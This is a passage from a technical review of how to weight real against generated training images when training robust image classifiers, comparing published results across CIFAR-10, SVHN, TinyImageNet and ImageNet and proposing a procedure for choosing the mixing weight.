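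Adding generated images improved robust accuracy by six to ten points, and guidance changed it by −0.1 to +0.7 points. The standard deviations are 0.1 to 0.3 points, so several of the changes from guidance could be chance. On a traffic-sign dataset, ordinary DDPM images improved robust accuracy by ten points, and guidance added another 0.3.

The paper's ablation tables are another reason for caution. They list guided models with exactly the same clean accuracies as the main results, but with robust accuracies about three points lower. Ouyang and colleagues used a stricter combination of attacks for the ablations, but when Gowal and colleagues ran that combination on their own CIFAR-10 models, the results differed from AutoAttack's by at most about 0.1 points.

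Selection tests by Ouyang and colleagues slightly favour harder images near the boundary, which seems to contradict the advice to separate the classes. Ouyang and colleagues kept either the guided images that the labeller was surest about or those with the largest gradient of the robust loss, which are hard to classify under attack. The hard images gave 55.2% against 53.9% when 50,000 were kept, and 57.2% against 56.8% when a million were kept, so the choice seems to matter mainly when the set is small.

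### Measuring complementarity and coverage

FID compares two sets of images as wholes, so it can't detect copying. A generator that had memorised the training set would get a nearly perfect score but add nothing new. Gowal and colleagues therefore also measured how far the generated images add realistic points that the training set lacks (complementarity) and how much of the real distribution they reach (coverage).

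Both measures find nearest neighbours using Inception features, reduced to 100 dimensions, from 10,000 training images, the 10,000 test images and 10,000 generated images. Complementarity is measured by finding the closest other image to each generated one and recording which of the three sets it came from. With an ideal generator, each set would supply a third of the neighbours, because nothing would distinguish generated images from training or test images. With a generator that memorised its training data, all the neighbours would come from the training set.

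To measure coverage, they found the closest training image and the closest test image to each generated image, then counted the distinct matches in each set. Even a perfect generator would cover far less than 100%, because some real images, by chance, would not be the closest match to any generated image. CIFAR-10's own training images cover 52.3% of the test images, so that is the realistic ceiling for test coverage.

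For comparison, the table includes mixup, which blends pairs of training images. The last column gives the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 trained with a million images from each generator, at that generator's best α.

| Source | Neighbour in training set | Neighbour in test set | Neighbour among generated | Training images covered | Test images covered | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
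| mixup | 90.3% | 3.9% | 5.8% | 90.4% | 45.6% | 7.71 | – |
| Gaussian | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 12.4% | 12.2% | 117.6 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 12.0% | 12.1% | 75.9% | 34.2% | 33.8% | 26.4 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 15.0% | 14.8% | 70.2% | 38.9% | 39.1% | 13.8 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 44.7% | 50.2% | 48.3% | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 29.3% | 29.2% | 41.5% | 49.1% | 49.1% | 3.15 | 60.73% |

Mixup has a better FID than BigGAN, but its images stay close to the training images they were mixed from. Four other ways of distorting training images gave similar results, with at most 9% of neighbours in the test set. This may be why such methods have done little to improve robust training. The Gaussian images have the opposite problem, since nearly all of them are closer to another Gaussian image than to any photograph.

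StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM, but DDPM gives a robust accuracy 2.6 points higher, so FID is less useful for choosing between kinds of generator than for tuning one. Gowal and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2 slightly memorised the training set, because its images are closer to training images than to test images. The gap in coverage, 50.2% against 48.3%, is better evidence of this than the gap in neighbours, 28.1% against 27.2%, which is hardly larger than its sampling error of about 0.7 points.

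The measures also depend on which network produces the features. When Gowal and colleagues repeated the test with features from another network, 31.2% of the nearest neighbours of DDPM's samples were in the training set and 26.4% were in the test set. The nearest-neighbour test is good at identifying a poor generator, but it can't reliably rank two good ones.

### Training on generated images alone

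A more direct check is to set α to 0, so that a robust classifier trains only on generated images, and then test it on real ones. Gowal and colleagues did this with images from BigGAN and DDPM. They also tested each classifier on 10,000 new images from the generator that produced its training data.

The BigGAN model reached 43.34% on real test images, 11 points below a model trained on the real data alone. It scored about 95% on new BigGAN images, 51.61 points higher than on real ones. The DDPM model reached 58.43% on real images and about 64% on new DDPM images, a gap of 5.74 points.

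The model trained on BigGAN images did just as well on new BigGAN images as on its training images, so it had not simply memorised them. It had learned a distribution much easier than the real one, probably because BigGAN's images vary too little. The confidence filter may have widened this difference in difficulty by keeping the easiest images.

A high score on held-out generated images therefore doesn't indicate quality, and validation images should always be real. The check is quick, since Gowal and colleagues trained a small network in 22 minutes on 32 TPU cores. But a generator that does poorly at α = 0 can still be useful. Mixed with real data at the best α, the BigGAN images gave 55.99%, 1.6 points better than real data alone.

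### How α changes the realism and coverage of the mixture

In terms of their conditions, Gowal and colleagues also describe mixing in real data as equivalent to using a better generator and labeller, because a share α of the images is certainly real and correctly labelled. If the labeller is right on a share q of the generated images, the share of correct labels in the mixture is α + (1 − α)q. For q = 0.745 and α = 0.3, that is 82%.

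The cost is complementarity. Consider a region W of the space of possible images. The probability that a training draw falls in W is

$$\alpha\,\frac{\text{number of real training images in }W}{n}+(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{gen}}(W),$$

where P_gen(W) is the probability that a generated image falls in W. Real data adds coverage only where the training set already has points. If W contains no training image, the first term is zero, and raising α only makes such images rarer.

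If one generated image in a thousand shows a bird from an angle that no training image has, a batch of 1,024 contains on average 0.7 such images at α = 0.3 and 0.2 at α = 0.8. The lower α gives the classifier more chances to learn from these images, which helps if the generator renders the angle well and hurts if it renders it badly.

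## What happens to accuracy as the weight changes

Gowal and colleagues measured the effect of α by training a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with different proportions of real images in each batch. They used ε = 8/255, and each generator supplied a million images. For every setting they trained two networks, kept the one that did better on 1,024 held-out images, and tested it with a sequence of attacks much like AutoAttack. Ten networks trained only on real images had an average robust accuracy of 54.44%, with a standard deviation of 0.39 points.

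### CIFAR-10 with good and bad generators

Even the blurry Gaussian images helped at every α from 0.5 to 0.9, but robust accuracy dropped when α was below 0.5. The best value was 0.8, which added 0.93 points. That gain is only a little more than two standard deviations, and picking the best of several settings favours lucky runs, so the peak alone would be weak evidence. The improvement over the baseline across the whole range from 0.5 to 0.9 is more convincing.

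Better generators helped more. With each at its best α, StyleGAN2 added 3.73 points and DDPM added 6.29. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) report gains of 1.55 points for BigGAN and 1.07 for VDVAE, and call both significant. Gowal and colleagues use that word only for StyleGAN2 and DDPM. The BigGAN and VDVAE gains are small but probably real, at roughly four and three standard deviations respectively.

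The two papers come from the same group and report identical DDPM results on CIFAR-10, so they count as one experiment and not as a result with a replication. (They disagree about how long these runs lasted: 800 epochs in the earlier paper and 400 in the later one.)

Gowal and colleagues plotted a curve for every generator but named the best α only for the Gaussian images. The best α for DDPM was probably 0.3, since Rebuffi and colleagues used 0.3 as their default and their main DDPM result, 60.73%, is also the highest point of the sweep.

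The DDPM and BigGAN curves differ even more at α = 0 than at their peaks. There, DDPM images alone did four points better than real images alone, and BigGAN images alone did eleven points worse. If someone has to guess α, giving real data too little weight therefore loses less accuracy than giving it too much with DDPM, and the reverse is true with BigGAN.

### How sharp is the peak?

In the averaging problem, the error is a parabola in α. If robust accuracy followed a parabola too, three measurements would be enough to locate its peak. Let a be the drop from the peak to α = 0 and b the drop from the peak to α = 1. Then

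$$\alpha^*=\frac{\sqrt a}{\sqrt a+\sqrt b},\qquad \text{loss at }\alpha=(\sqrt a+\sqrt b)^2\,(\alpha-\alpha^*)^2.$$

For DDPM, a is 2.30 and b is 6.29, which puts the peak at 0.38, fairly close to 0.3. For BigGAN, a is 12.65 and b is 1.55, which puts the peak at 0.74. As another rough check, the best α for the Gaussian images is 0.8, so the averaging problem predicts that mixing helps from 0.6 to 1. The measured range was 0.5 to 0.9.

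This calculation gives only a rough estimate, because robust accuracy may not follow a parabola and noise in the three measurements shifts the result. For DDPM, setting α 0.1 away from its best value would lower robust accuracy by about 0.16 points, less than the difference between two runs of the same recipe. Setting it 0.3 away would lower accuracy by about 1.5 points. A sweep with one or two runs per setting can therefore find the right region but can't reliably choose between neighbouring values.

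### What the training curves add

Rebuffi and colleagues also tracked robust accuracy during training, with α tuned separately for each generator. Only the DDPM images prevented robust overfitting. With BigGAN and VDVAE images, robust accuracy still fell after the learning rate dropped.

A high α may contribute to this. Over 400 epochs, each real CIFAR-10 image appears 120 times at α = 0.3 and 320 times at α = 0.8. A poor generator requires a high α, which brings back much of the repetition that the generated images were supposed to reduce.

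With 500,000 real photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images and a default α of 0.3, the same network reached 63.05%, so in 2021 adding DDPM images still gave accuracy about two points lower than adding real photographs.

### Newer diffusion images and the choice between 0.2 and 0.3

Wang and colleagues closed that gap in 2023 with EDM, the newer diffusion model. They reached 63.35% robust accuracy with a million EDM images and the same network. When they repeated the sweep of α, both clean and robust accuracy peaked at 0.3. Training on generated images alone again beat training on real images alone.

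The best α stayed at about 0.3 although the generator had improved. The curve is flat near the peak, so a small drop, say from 0.3 to 0.25, would not have shown up. One might expect some drop, since a less biased generator should get more weight.

With 5 million images, Wang and colleagues compared only two values, 0.2 and 0.3, in three training set-ups.

| Batch size | Epochs | Robust accuracy, α = 0.2 | Robust accuracy, α = 0.3 | Difference | Clean accuracy, α = 0.2 | Clean accuracy, α = 0.3 |
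|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 400 | 64.25% | 64.05% | 0.20 | 91.15% | 91.07% |
| 1,024 | 800 | 65.53% | 65.40% | 0.13 | 91.87% | 91.72% |
| 2,048 | 1,600 | 66.34% | 66.29% | 0.05 | 92.16% | 91.88% |

They conclude from thin evidence that 0.2 is consistently better. Repeated runs of one configuration had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.17. The average difference in the table is 0.13, with a standard error of about 0.10. Even if the two values were equally good, 0.2 would do better in all three comparisons one time in eight. The differences in clean accuracy are about as uncertain.

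The table does show that the choice between 0.2 and 0.3 hardly matters here. Going from the smallest set-up to the largest raised robust accuracy by 2.1 points, ten times the largest difference in robust accuracy between the two weights.

All these sweeps used the same network size. Larger networks gain about as much from generated data. For a WRN-70-16, a million DDPM images raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 63.58%. The earlier argument about capacity suggests that larger networks should also tolerate a lower α, but these experiments don't test that.

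### CIFAR-100, SVHN, TinyImageNet and ImageNet

Gowal and colleagues repeated the sweep on CIFAR-100, SVHN and TinyImageNet with a million DDPM images for each. The table compares real data alone with the mixture. The α for SVHN and TinyImageNet is the one Wang and colleagues list for these results, and the α for the two CIFAR datasets is the default of Rebuffi and colleagues. The perturbation limit is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the others.

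| Dataset and network | α | Clean, real only | Clean, mixed | Robust, real only | Robust, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 0.3 | 84.32% | 85.97% | 54.44% | 60.73% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 0.3 | 59.05% | 59.18% | 28.75% | 31.23% |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 0.4 | 92.87% | 94.15% | 56.83% | 60.90% |
| TinyImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 0.3 | 51.56% | 60.95% | 21.56% | 26.66% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152, 100 epochs | 0.8 | 64.79% | 66.09% | 40.04% | 42.31% |
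| ImageNet, ResNet-152, 200 epochs | 0.8 | 68.74% | 68.78% | 44.44% | 45.30% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 200 epochs | 0.8 | 67.40% | 67.84% | 42.57% | 42.75% |

Mixing real and synthetic data added 2.48 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, 4.07 on SVHN and 5.10 on TinyImageNet. The TinyImageNet gain is hard to compare with the others because its generator was trained on all of ImageNet, and so added information from images outside the training set.

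For ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues report only one weight on the real data, α = 0.8, with 5 million generated images, so these runs don't show how accuracy changes with the weight. ImageNet has about 1.3 million real training images, so each real image counted about 15 times as much as a generated one. Pooling the two sets would have given an α of about 0.2.

With the ResNet-152, the gain was 2.27 points after 100 epochs but only 0.86 after 200. In the shorter run, generated images may therefore have helped partly by speeding up progress towards an accuracy that real data alone nearly reaches with more training. The ResNet-50 gained almost nothing. Generated images helped little at this α, but a much lower one might have done better or worse, so we can't conclude from these runs that ImageNet needs a high α.

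Wang and colleagues used a real-data weight of α = 0.2 on SVHN, half the earlier value. Their generator was much better there than the DDPM, with an FID of 1.39 compared with 4.89, and robust accuracy rose from 60.90% to 61.85% with the same number of images and epochs. According to the theory, the weight on real data should be lower when the generator is better. But Wang and colleagues changed both at once, so the gain can't be credited to the weight.

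### Clean accuracy follows its own curve

The usual ways of raising robust accuracy, such as increasing β in TRADES, lower clean accuracy. Adding generated data often raises both. Clean accuracy has room to improve because robust classifiers start far below ordinary ones, at 84.3% compared with 95.7% on CIFAR-10.

In the CIFAR-10 sweep, the largest gain in clean accuracy at any α was 3.45 points with StyleGAN2 images, 2.05 with DDPM images and 1.27 with BigGAN images. VDVAE images did not improve clean accuracy, although they slightly improved robust accuracy. StyleGAN2 images did clearly worse than DDPM images on robust accuracy, despite their larger gain in clean accuracy. Gowal and colleagues conclude that improvements in clean and robust accuracy are not always correlated, either positively or negatively.

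The two scores can also peak at different weights. With DDPM images, the α that gave the best robust accuracy raised clean accuracy by 1.65 points, which was 0.40 less than the largest clean gain, reached at another α. With EDM images, both scores peaked at α = 0.3. Compared with training without generated data, robust accuracy rose by 9 points and clean accuracy by about 6.6, a much larger clean gain than with DDPM.

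Clean and robust accuracy diverged more on other datasets. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose by 9.4 points, nearly twice the robust gain. On CIFAR-100, it rose by only 0.13 points. The weaker labeller used for CIFAR-100 probably contributed to the small gain, since its mistakes affect the clean term of TRADES. Wang and colleagues reached 68.06% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a generator that takes the class as an input. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because their generator was also better in other ways.

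Clean accuracy can change while robust accuracy stays the same. Rebuffi and colleagues added CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image onto another, to their DDPM runs on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy rose from 85.97% to 87.33%, while robust accuracy stayed at 60.73%. Anyone who tunes α on clean accuracy because it is quick to measure may therefore choose the wrong value.

### Certified accuracy levels off near the same weight

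The certified networks that Altstidl and colleagues trained have a known limit on how fast their class scores can change as the input changes. If the top class's lead is too large for any input change within ε to erase, the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same under all such changes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with this guarantee.

Two kinds of network were trained on CIFAR-10 with varying shares of generated images, using the EDM images from Wang and colleagues. One, an ℓ∞-dist net, had to withstand changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value. The other, LOT, had to withstand a total change of 36/255, measured as a straight-line distance. Clean accuracy stopped rising once about 60% of the images were generated (α = 0.4), and certified accuracy stopped rising at about 70% (α = 0.3). In every case, generated images alone gave better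 results than real images alone.

With two very different training methods, accuracy reached a plateau near the weight that works best for adversarial training. These results aren't fully independent, because both methods used the same generated images. Altstidl and colleagues warn that small changes, even a different random seed, can move certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point, so they can't have located the start of the plateau very precisely.

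At α = 0.3, a million generated images raised the certified accuracy of the ℓ∞-dist net from 34.25% to 36.98% and its clean accuracy from 57.34% to 61.04%. For another network, SortNet, with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting), certified accuracy rose from 39.72% to 41.23%, but clean accuracy fell from 53.38% to 52.50%.

Networks gained more from generated data when they had overfitted more without it. SortNet with dropout had a gap of 4.2 points between clean accuracy on training and test images, and generated data added at most 1.6 points of certified accuracy in the standard training time. Without dropout, the gap was 12.9 points and the gain was 4.3. Generated images seem to prevent some of the same overfitting as dropout, so a network that is already well protected against overfitting should need fewer of them.

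### Distribution shift: two measures that move apart

Classifiers also fail on unaltered images that look unlike the training set, such as sketches of familiar objects. In *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, Bansal and Grover (2023) trained ImageNet classifiers, without any attack, on 1.3 million real images (α = 1), 1.3 million images from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion (α = 0), or both sets together (α = 0.5).

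They tested the classifiers on sketches (ImageNet-Sketch), paintings and other renditions (ImageNet-R), newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2) and photographs of objects in unusual positions (ObjectNet). Besides accuracy, they measured effective robustness, which is a classifier's accuracy on a shifted test set minus the accuracy expected of a standard classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy. They calculated the expected accuracy by fitting a straight line that relates standard classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet to their accuracy on the shifted set.

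The accuracies below are for one network, a ResNeXt-50, and the effective robustness is an average over five networks.

| α | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on the four shifted sets | Average effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.4% | 44.1% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 78.4% | 50.6% | 8.6 |
| 0 | 32.4% | 26.2% | 35.6 |

As the share of generated data grows, effective robustness keeps rising, but accuracy on the shifted test sets rises at first and then falls sharply. Someone who chose the weight α by effective robustness alone would discard the real data and get a classifier that is less accurate on every test set.

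The figure of 35.6 is also misleading. The ResNeXt-50 trained only on generated images had an effective robustness of 49.9 points on ObjectNet but classified only 19.4% of the images correctly, so the line must have predicted an accuracy of about −30%. Bansal and Grover fitted the line to standard classifiers, which do far better on ImageNet, and its predictions are not meaningful at an ImageNet accuracy of 32%. The 8.6 points for the mixture are more trustworthy because the classifier trained on the mixture is as accurate on ImageNet as the one trained only on real images.

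Nearly all of the mixture's gain came from two of the test sets. For the ResNeXt-50, accuracy rose from 25.0% to 40.1% on sketches and from 42.2% to 56.2% on renditions, but fell by one or two points on the two sets of photographs. Much of this is due to the prompts, some of which specified sketches and renditions. In a smaller experiment with 100 classes, adding generated images raised accuracy on sketches from 28.6% to 35.7% when every prompt specified a photo, and to 48.4% with 80 varied prompts.

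A generator that matches the real data more closely can be less useful when the test data is shifted. Bansal and Grover fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on ImageNet, which raised the ImageNet accuracy of a classifier trained only on generated images from 32.4% to 38.1%. But when the generated images were mixed equally with real data, average accuracy on the shifted sets was 43.3% with the fine-tuned model and 50.6% with the unmodified one. Some of the generator's "bias" helps when the test images differ from the real training set, so the best α depends on the test images as well as on the generator.

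They also varied the amounts of real and generated data separately for the 100 classes, giving pooled values of α between 0.11 and 0.67. More data of either kind improved accuracy on the shifted sets. Because the total number of images changed along with α, this experiment doesn't separate the effect of the weight from the effect of adding data.

### Image corruptions and stylised images

Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, looked at random damage to images, such as noise. They used a smaller network, a WRN-28-4, without adversarial training, and a million generated images for each dataset. They also applied style transfer, which repaints an image in the colours and textures of a painting but keeps its shapes. Their λ is the generated share, so α is 1 − λ. (Their own α is the strength of the style transfer.)

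Accuracy was highest at λ of about 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and about 0.6 on TinyImageNet (α = 0.5 and 0.4). These runs combined style transfer with TrivialAugment, which applies a random distortion, such as a rotation or colour change, to each training image. When other strong distortions replaced style transfer, the best share of generated images was lower and those images helped less. This fits the SortNet result, since distortions also reduce overfitting.

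The benefit varied with the dataset. Adding only generated images raised accuracy on corrupted images from 48.8% to 52.0% for CIFAR-100 and from 24.6% to 33.7% for TinyImageNet. The TinyImageNet generator was again trained on ImageNet, so the larger gain partly reflects the extra photographs in its training data. When added to style transfer and TrivialAugment, generated images raised accuracy by 1.5 points for CIFAR-100 and 3.6 for TinyImageNet.

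The best α is probably somewhat higher than these values. Siedel and colleagues chose λ using a fifth of the training images as a validation set, but the generator had been trained on those same images. The validation images therefore resembled the generated ones more than new photographs would, and they warn that this made them overestimate the best λ. When an automatic search adjusted the settings during training, it moved from the starting value of 0.5 towards more real data.

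They also found that style transfer improves the classifier even though it makes FID much worse. On CIFAR-100 at α = 0.3, accuracy on uncorrupted images peaked when they stylised 40% of the generated images, which raised FID from 3.3 to 9.6. Accuracy on corrupted images peaked at 50%, with an FID of 13.1. Setting α from FID alone would therefore have given these useful images too little weight.

### Recent work and the best weights so far

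Newer comparisons also find that a mixture beats either source alone, but their best weights differ. Siedel and colleagues found the best weight to be 0.4 to 0.5, while Shidani and colleagues found it to be about 0.33 in a brain-scan experiment published in 2026. Neither group used adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* does, and it follows the CIFAR recipe of Wang and colleagues with 1, 20 and 50 million generated images. It applies the recipe even to a vision transformer, a very different kind of network from the one in the original sweep. Reusing the recipe makes results comparable across papers, but it doesn't test whether 0.2 or 0.3 suits the new networks.

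In the CIFAR-10 sweeps with diffusion images, the generated images alone beat the real images alone, and the best α was about 0.3. This matches the averaging problem, where the best α is below one half exactly when the generated data alone has the smaller error. The search by Sehwag and colleagues ended at 0.4, which is also below one half. The Gaussian images need a much higher α.

The table lists these weights. "Sweep" means the experimenters compared a range of values, and "used" means they report results for that value without comparing it with others.

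| Type of robustness | Real data | Generated data | Number generated | α | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | CIFAR-10 | Gaussian | 1 million | 0.8 | sweep | Gowal and colleagues |
| Adversarial | CIFAR-10 | DDPM | 1 million | probably 0.3 | sweep | Rebuffi and colleagues |
| Adversarial | CIFAR-10 | EDM | 1 million | 0.3 | sweep | Wang and colleagues |
| Adversarial | CIFAR-10 | EDM | 5 million | 0.2 or 0.3 | two values compared | Wang and colleagues |
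| Adversarial | SVHN | DDPM | 1 million | 0.4 | sweep | Gowal and colleagues |
| Adversarial | SVHN | EDM | 1 million | 0.2 | used | Wang and colleagues |
| Adversarial | TinyImageNet | DDPM trained on ImageNet | 1 million | 0.3 | sweep | Gowal and colleagues |
| Adversarial | TinyImageNet | EDM trained on TinyImageNet | 1 million | 0.4 | used | Wang and colleagues |
| Adversarial | TinyImageNet | EDM trained on ImageNet | 1 million | 0.2 | used | Wang and colleagues |
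| Adversarial | ImageNet | DDPM | 5 million | 0.8 | used | Gowal and colleagues |
| Certified | CIFAR-10 | EDM | 1 to 10 million | 0.3 | sweep | Altstidl and colleagues |
| Distribution shift | ImageNet | Stable Diffusion | 1.3 million | 0.5 | compared with 0 and 1 only | Bansal and Grover |
| Corruptions | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | EDM, partly stylised | 1 million | about 0.5 | sweep | Siedel and colleagues |
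| Corruptions | TinyImageNet | EDM trained on ImageNet, partly stylised | 1 million | about 0.4 | sweep | Siedel and colleagues |

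## Choosing the weight

The best weights in these experiments range from 0.2 to 0.8, so the weight needs to be tuned for each new dataset or generator. A practical way to do this is to estimate a starting value, train at a few widely spaced values around it, and compare robust accuracy on real images that neither the classifier nor the generator was trained on.

### A starting value

Two adversarial training runs give a better starting value than a rule of thumb. One uses only real data (α = 1), which most projects need anyway as a baseline, and the other uses only generated data (α = 0). For smooth models with plenty of data, the theory of Jain and colleagues puts the best weight at

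$$\alpha\approx\frac{E_g}{E_r+E_g},$$

where E_r and E_g are the excess errors of the real-only and generated-only runs. The excess is measured from a floor, the lowest error that the network could reach with unlimited real data.

Nobody knows this floor for robust error, but α doesn't depend on it very much. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Gowal and colleagues, robust error was 45.6% with real data alone and 41.6% with DDPM images alone. A floor of 25% gives α = 0.45 and a floor of 35% gives 0.38, while the measured peak was probably at 0.3. For BigGAN images, with an error of 56.7%, the same floors give 0.61 and 0.67. The formula therefore gives a value close enough to start from.

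If two runs are too expensive, one can start from a published weight for a similar problem and adjust it.

| Change | Effect on the best α | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Better generator | lower | clear for large differences (0.8 for Gaussian images, about 0.3 for diffusion images), but no visible change between DDPM and EDM |
| More generated images | slightly lower | theory predicts a small effect that levels off; measurements can't separate 0.2 from 0.3 |
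| More real images | higher | theory only |
| Larger network | lower | an argument about capacity, without a sweep on a larger network |
| Longer training | perhaps lower | each real image repeats more often, but results so far show no effect |

More synthetic images can't make up for a poor generator. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work showing that low-quality synthetic data limits the benefits of scaling up adversarial training.

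There is no sign that long runs need a lower α, even though they repeat each real image more often. At α = 0.3, a run of 1,600 epochs draws each real image 480 times, compared with 400 times in a 400-epoch run on real data alone. If repetition by itself caused robust overfitting, the advantage of α = 0.2 over α = 0.3 should grow as runs get longer. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, it shrank from 0.20 points at 400 epochs to 0.05 at 1,600, though batch size also changed and both differences are within the noise.

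For ordinary training, Shidani and colleagues recommend one to two synthetic examples for each real one, or α between 0.5 and 0.33. They suggest FID as a rough measure of the generator's mismatch. They also estimate the mismatch from the images' frequency spectra, but the formula that uses this estimate depends on pixel scale, so it can't determine α.

### A coarse grid

With a starting value in hand, the search can go as follows.

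1. Set aside some real images before training the generator, the labeller or the classifier.
2. Train at the starting value and at 0.2 on either side of it. With the runs at α = 0 and α = 1, that makes five.
3. Use the same network, loss, batch size and number of draws in every run.
4. Choose the best checkpoint of each run by its robust accuracy on half of the held-out images, and compare the runs on the other half.
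5. Draw a smooth curve through the five results and take α from its peak, instead of simply taking the highest result.
6. Retrain at that α with all the real images, and run AutoAttack once on the test set.

The first step is easy to get wrong. Wang and colleagues took their validation images from the CIFAR-10 training set, which their generator had also trained on. Siedel and colleagues warned about this overlap, which lowers the chosen α.

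Short trial runs are a poor way to choose the weight, because in the experiments by Xing and colleagues, differences between weights appeared only after about 75% of the epochs. At the speed Wang and colleagues report for their smaller network, five full runs of 400 epochs take nearly five days on four A100 processors.

An attack that takes little compute is good enough for choosing checkpoints but not for comparing weights that give similar results. In the six runs in which Wang and colleagues compared α = 0.2 with 0.3, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was between 0.7 and 1.1 points higher than under AutoAttack. That gap varied between runs by more than the difference in accuracy between the two weights.

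### What a validation set can distinguish

Robust accuracy on N images is a proportion, so its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). For p = 0.6 and N = 1,024, the size used in the main CIFAR-10 experiments, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. The difference between two networks tested on separate sets of that size would have a standard error of 2.2 points.

Testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because images that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If exactly one network is right on a share d of the images, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/N). The table assumes d is 10%.

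| Validation images | Standard error, one network | Standard error, difference on the same images |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.5 points | 1.0 point |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 0.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |

The validation set would need 100,000 images for the 0.20-point difference between α = 0.2 and 0.3 to be twice its standard error, and CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 in total. Even a set that large would not remove the random variation between training runs. Either value is therefore acceptable, and there is no point in searching for the better one.

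A validation set of 1,024 images can still rule out bad choices. Training on BigGAN images alone, for example, lowered the score by eleven points, far more than the standard error.

Choosing the highest of several noisy results also exaggerates the chosen network's accuracy. If five networks were equally good and each pair disagreed on 10% of 1,024 images, the best validation result would be about 0.8 points too high on average. The final accuracy should therefore be measured on images that played no part in the choice.

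Cross-validation would make better use of a small real set by using each image for both training and validation, but it normally requires a new training run for each split. Xing derived a formula that avoids these repeated runs for two-stage adversarial training in linear regression, but deep networks still require them.

### Early stopping, batch size and β

The best α can depend on the rule for stopping a run. Wang and colleagues trained a network on real data alone for 400 epochs, and it reached its best validation result at epoch 86. Its robust test accuracy was 54.6% at that point and 44.9% at the end. With 20 million generated images and α = 0.2, the best and last checkpoints differed by at most 0.3 points. Comparing only last checkpoints would therefore penalise a high α by almost ten points for a decline that early stopping prevents.

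The size of the generated set also matters. At α = 0.3, the drop after the best checkpoint was 6.9 points with 50,000 generated images and 0.8 points with 200,000. There was no measurable drop with 500,000.

Early stopping can still be necessary on larger problems. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) observed oscillating losses on ImageNet that led to overfitting even with synthetic data (*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*). After taking steps against this, they reached 71.54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

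Batch size and training length can each change accuracy by much more than a small adjustment to α. In tests by Wang and colleagues, raising the batch size from 128 to 2,048 with 5 million generated images improved robust accuracy from 63.9% to 65.5%. With 20 million images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%. Extra computing time is therefore better used for longer training than for testing more closely spaced values of α.

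Results from different experiments are also hard to compare. Wang and colleagues report 65.2% for a batch size of 512 in their batch-size test, but 64.1% and 64.3% in their test of α, although the stated network, number of images and training length are the same. An unstated setting apparently changed the result by about one percentage point, several times the effect of changing α from 0.2 to 0.3.

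The simplest way to choose β is to keep it fixed during the search over α, then try one lower and one higher value at the chosen α. If the best β is far from the fixed value, the comparison of weights needs repeating.

### From a small network to a large one

Searching for the weight on a small network takes much less computing than searching on a large one. Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 takes about 92 processor-hours to train for 400 epochs, and their WRN-70-16 takes about 530. They varied α only on the smaller network and used the resulting values for both. With a million generated images, the larger network reached 65.5% robust accuracy, compared with 63.4% for the smaller one.

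This shows that the weight is useful for the larger network, but not that it is the best one. If unrealistic images do harm larger networks less, a weight chosen on a small network will be somewhat too high. The drop in performance should be small, since an error of 0.1 in α loses about 0.16 points according to the rough parabola for DDPM images. A second search is more worthwhile when the dataset or the generator changes along with the network.

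### Predicting α from learning curves

The scaling law of Jain and colleagues can replace the runs on mixtures. It needs learning curves for real data alone and for generated data alone, each fitted with the formula error = A + Bn^(−β), where β is the scaling exponent. Suppose that six adversarial training runs gave these made-up results, chosen to resemble CIFAR-10:

| Real images only | Robust error | Generated images only | Robust error |
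|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 66.0% | 62,500 | 54.0% |
| 25,000 | 54.3% | 250,000 | 46.0% |
| 50,000 | 46.0% | 1 million | 42.0% |

On the real curve, the error falls by 11.7 points with the first doubling and 8.3 with the second. The ratio of these drops, 1.41, equals 2^β, so β is about 0.5. If later drops shrink by the same factor, they total another 20 points, which puts the floor at 26%.

On the generated curve, the drops are 8 and 4 points for each fourfold increase. The remaining drops add up to 4 points, so unlimited generated data would give an error of 38%. That is 12 points above the floor, and this gap is the generator's bias. With these values the law becomes

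$$\text{error}(\alpha)=0.26+(1-\alpha)^2(0.12)+\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2(0.04)^2+\alpha^2(0.20)^2}.$$

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted robust accuracy | 58.0% | 60.2% | 61.2% | 61.5% | 61.3% | 60.8% | 58.9% | 54.0% |

The best α is about 0.3, and anything from 0.2 to 0.4 comes within 0.3 points of the peak.

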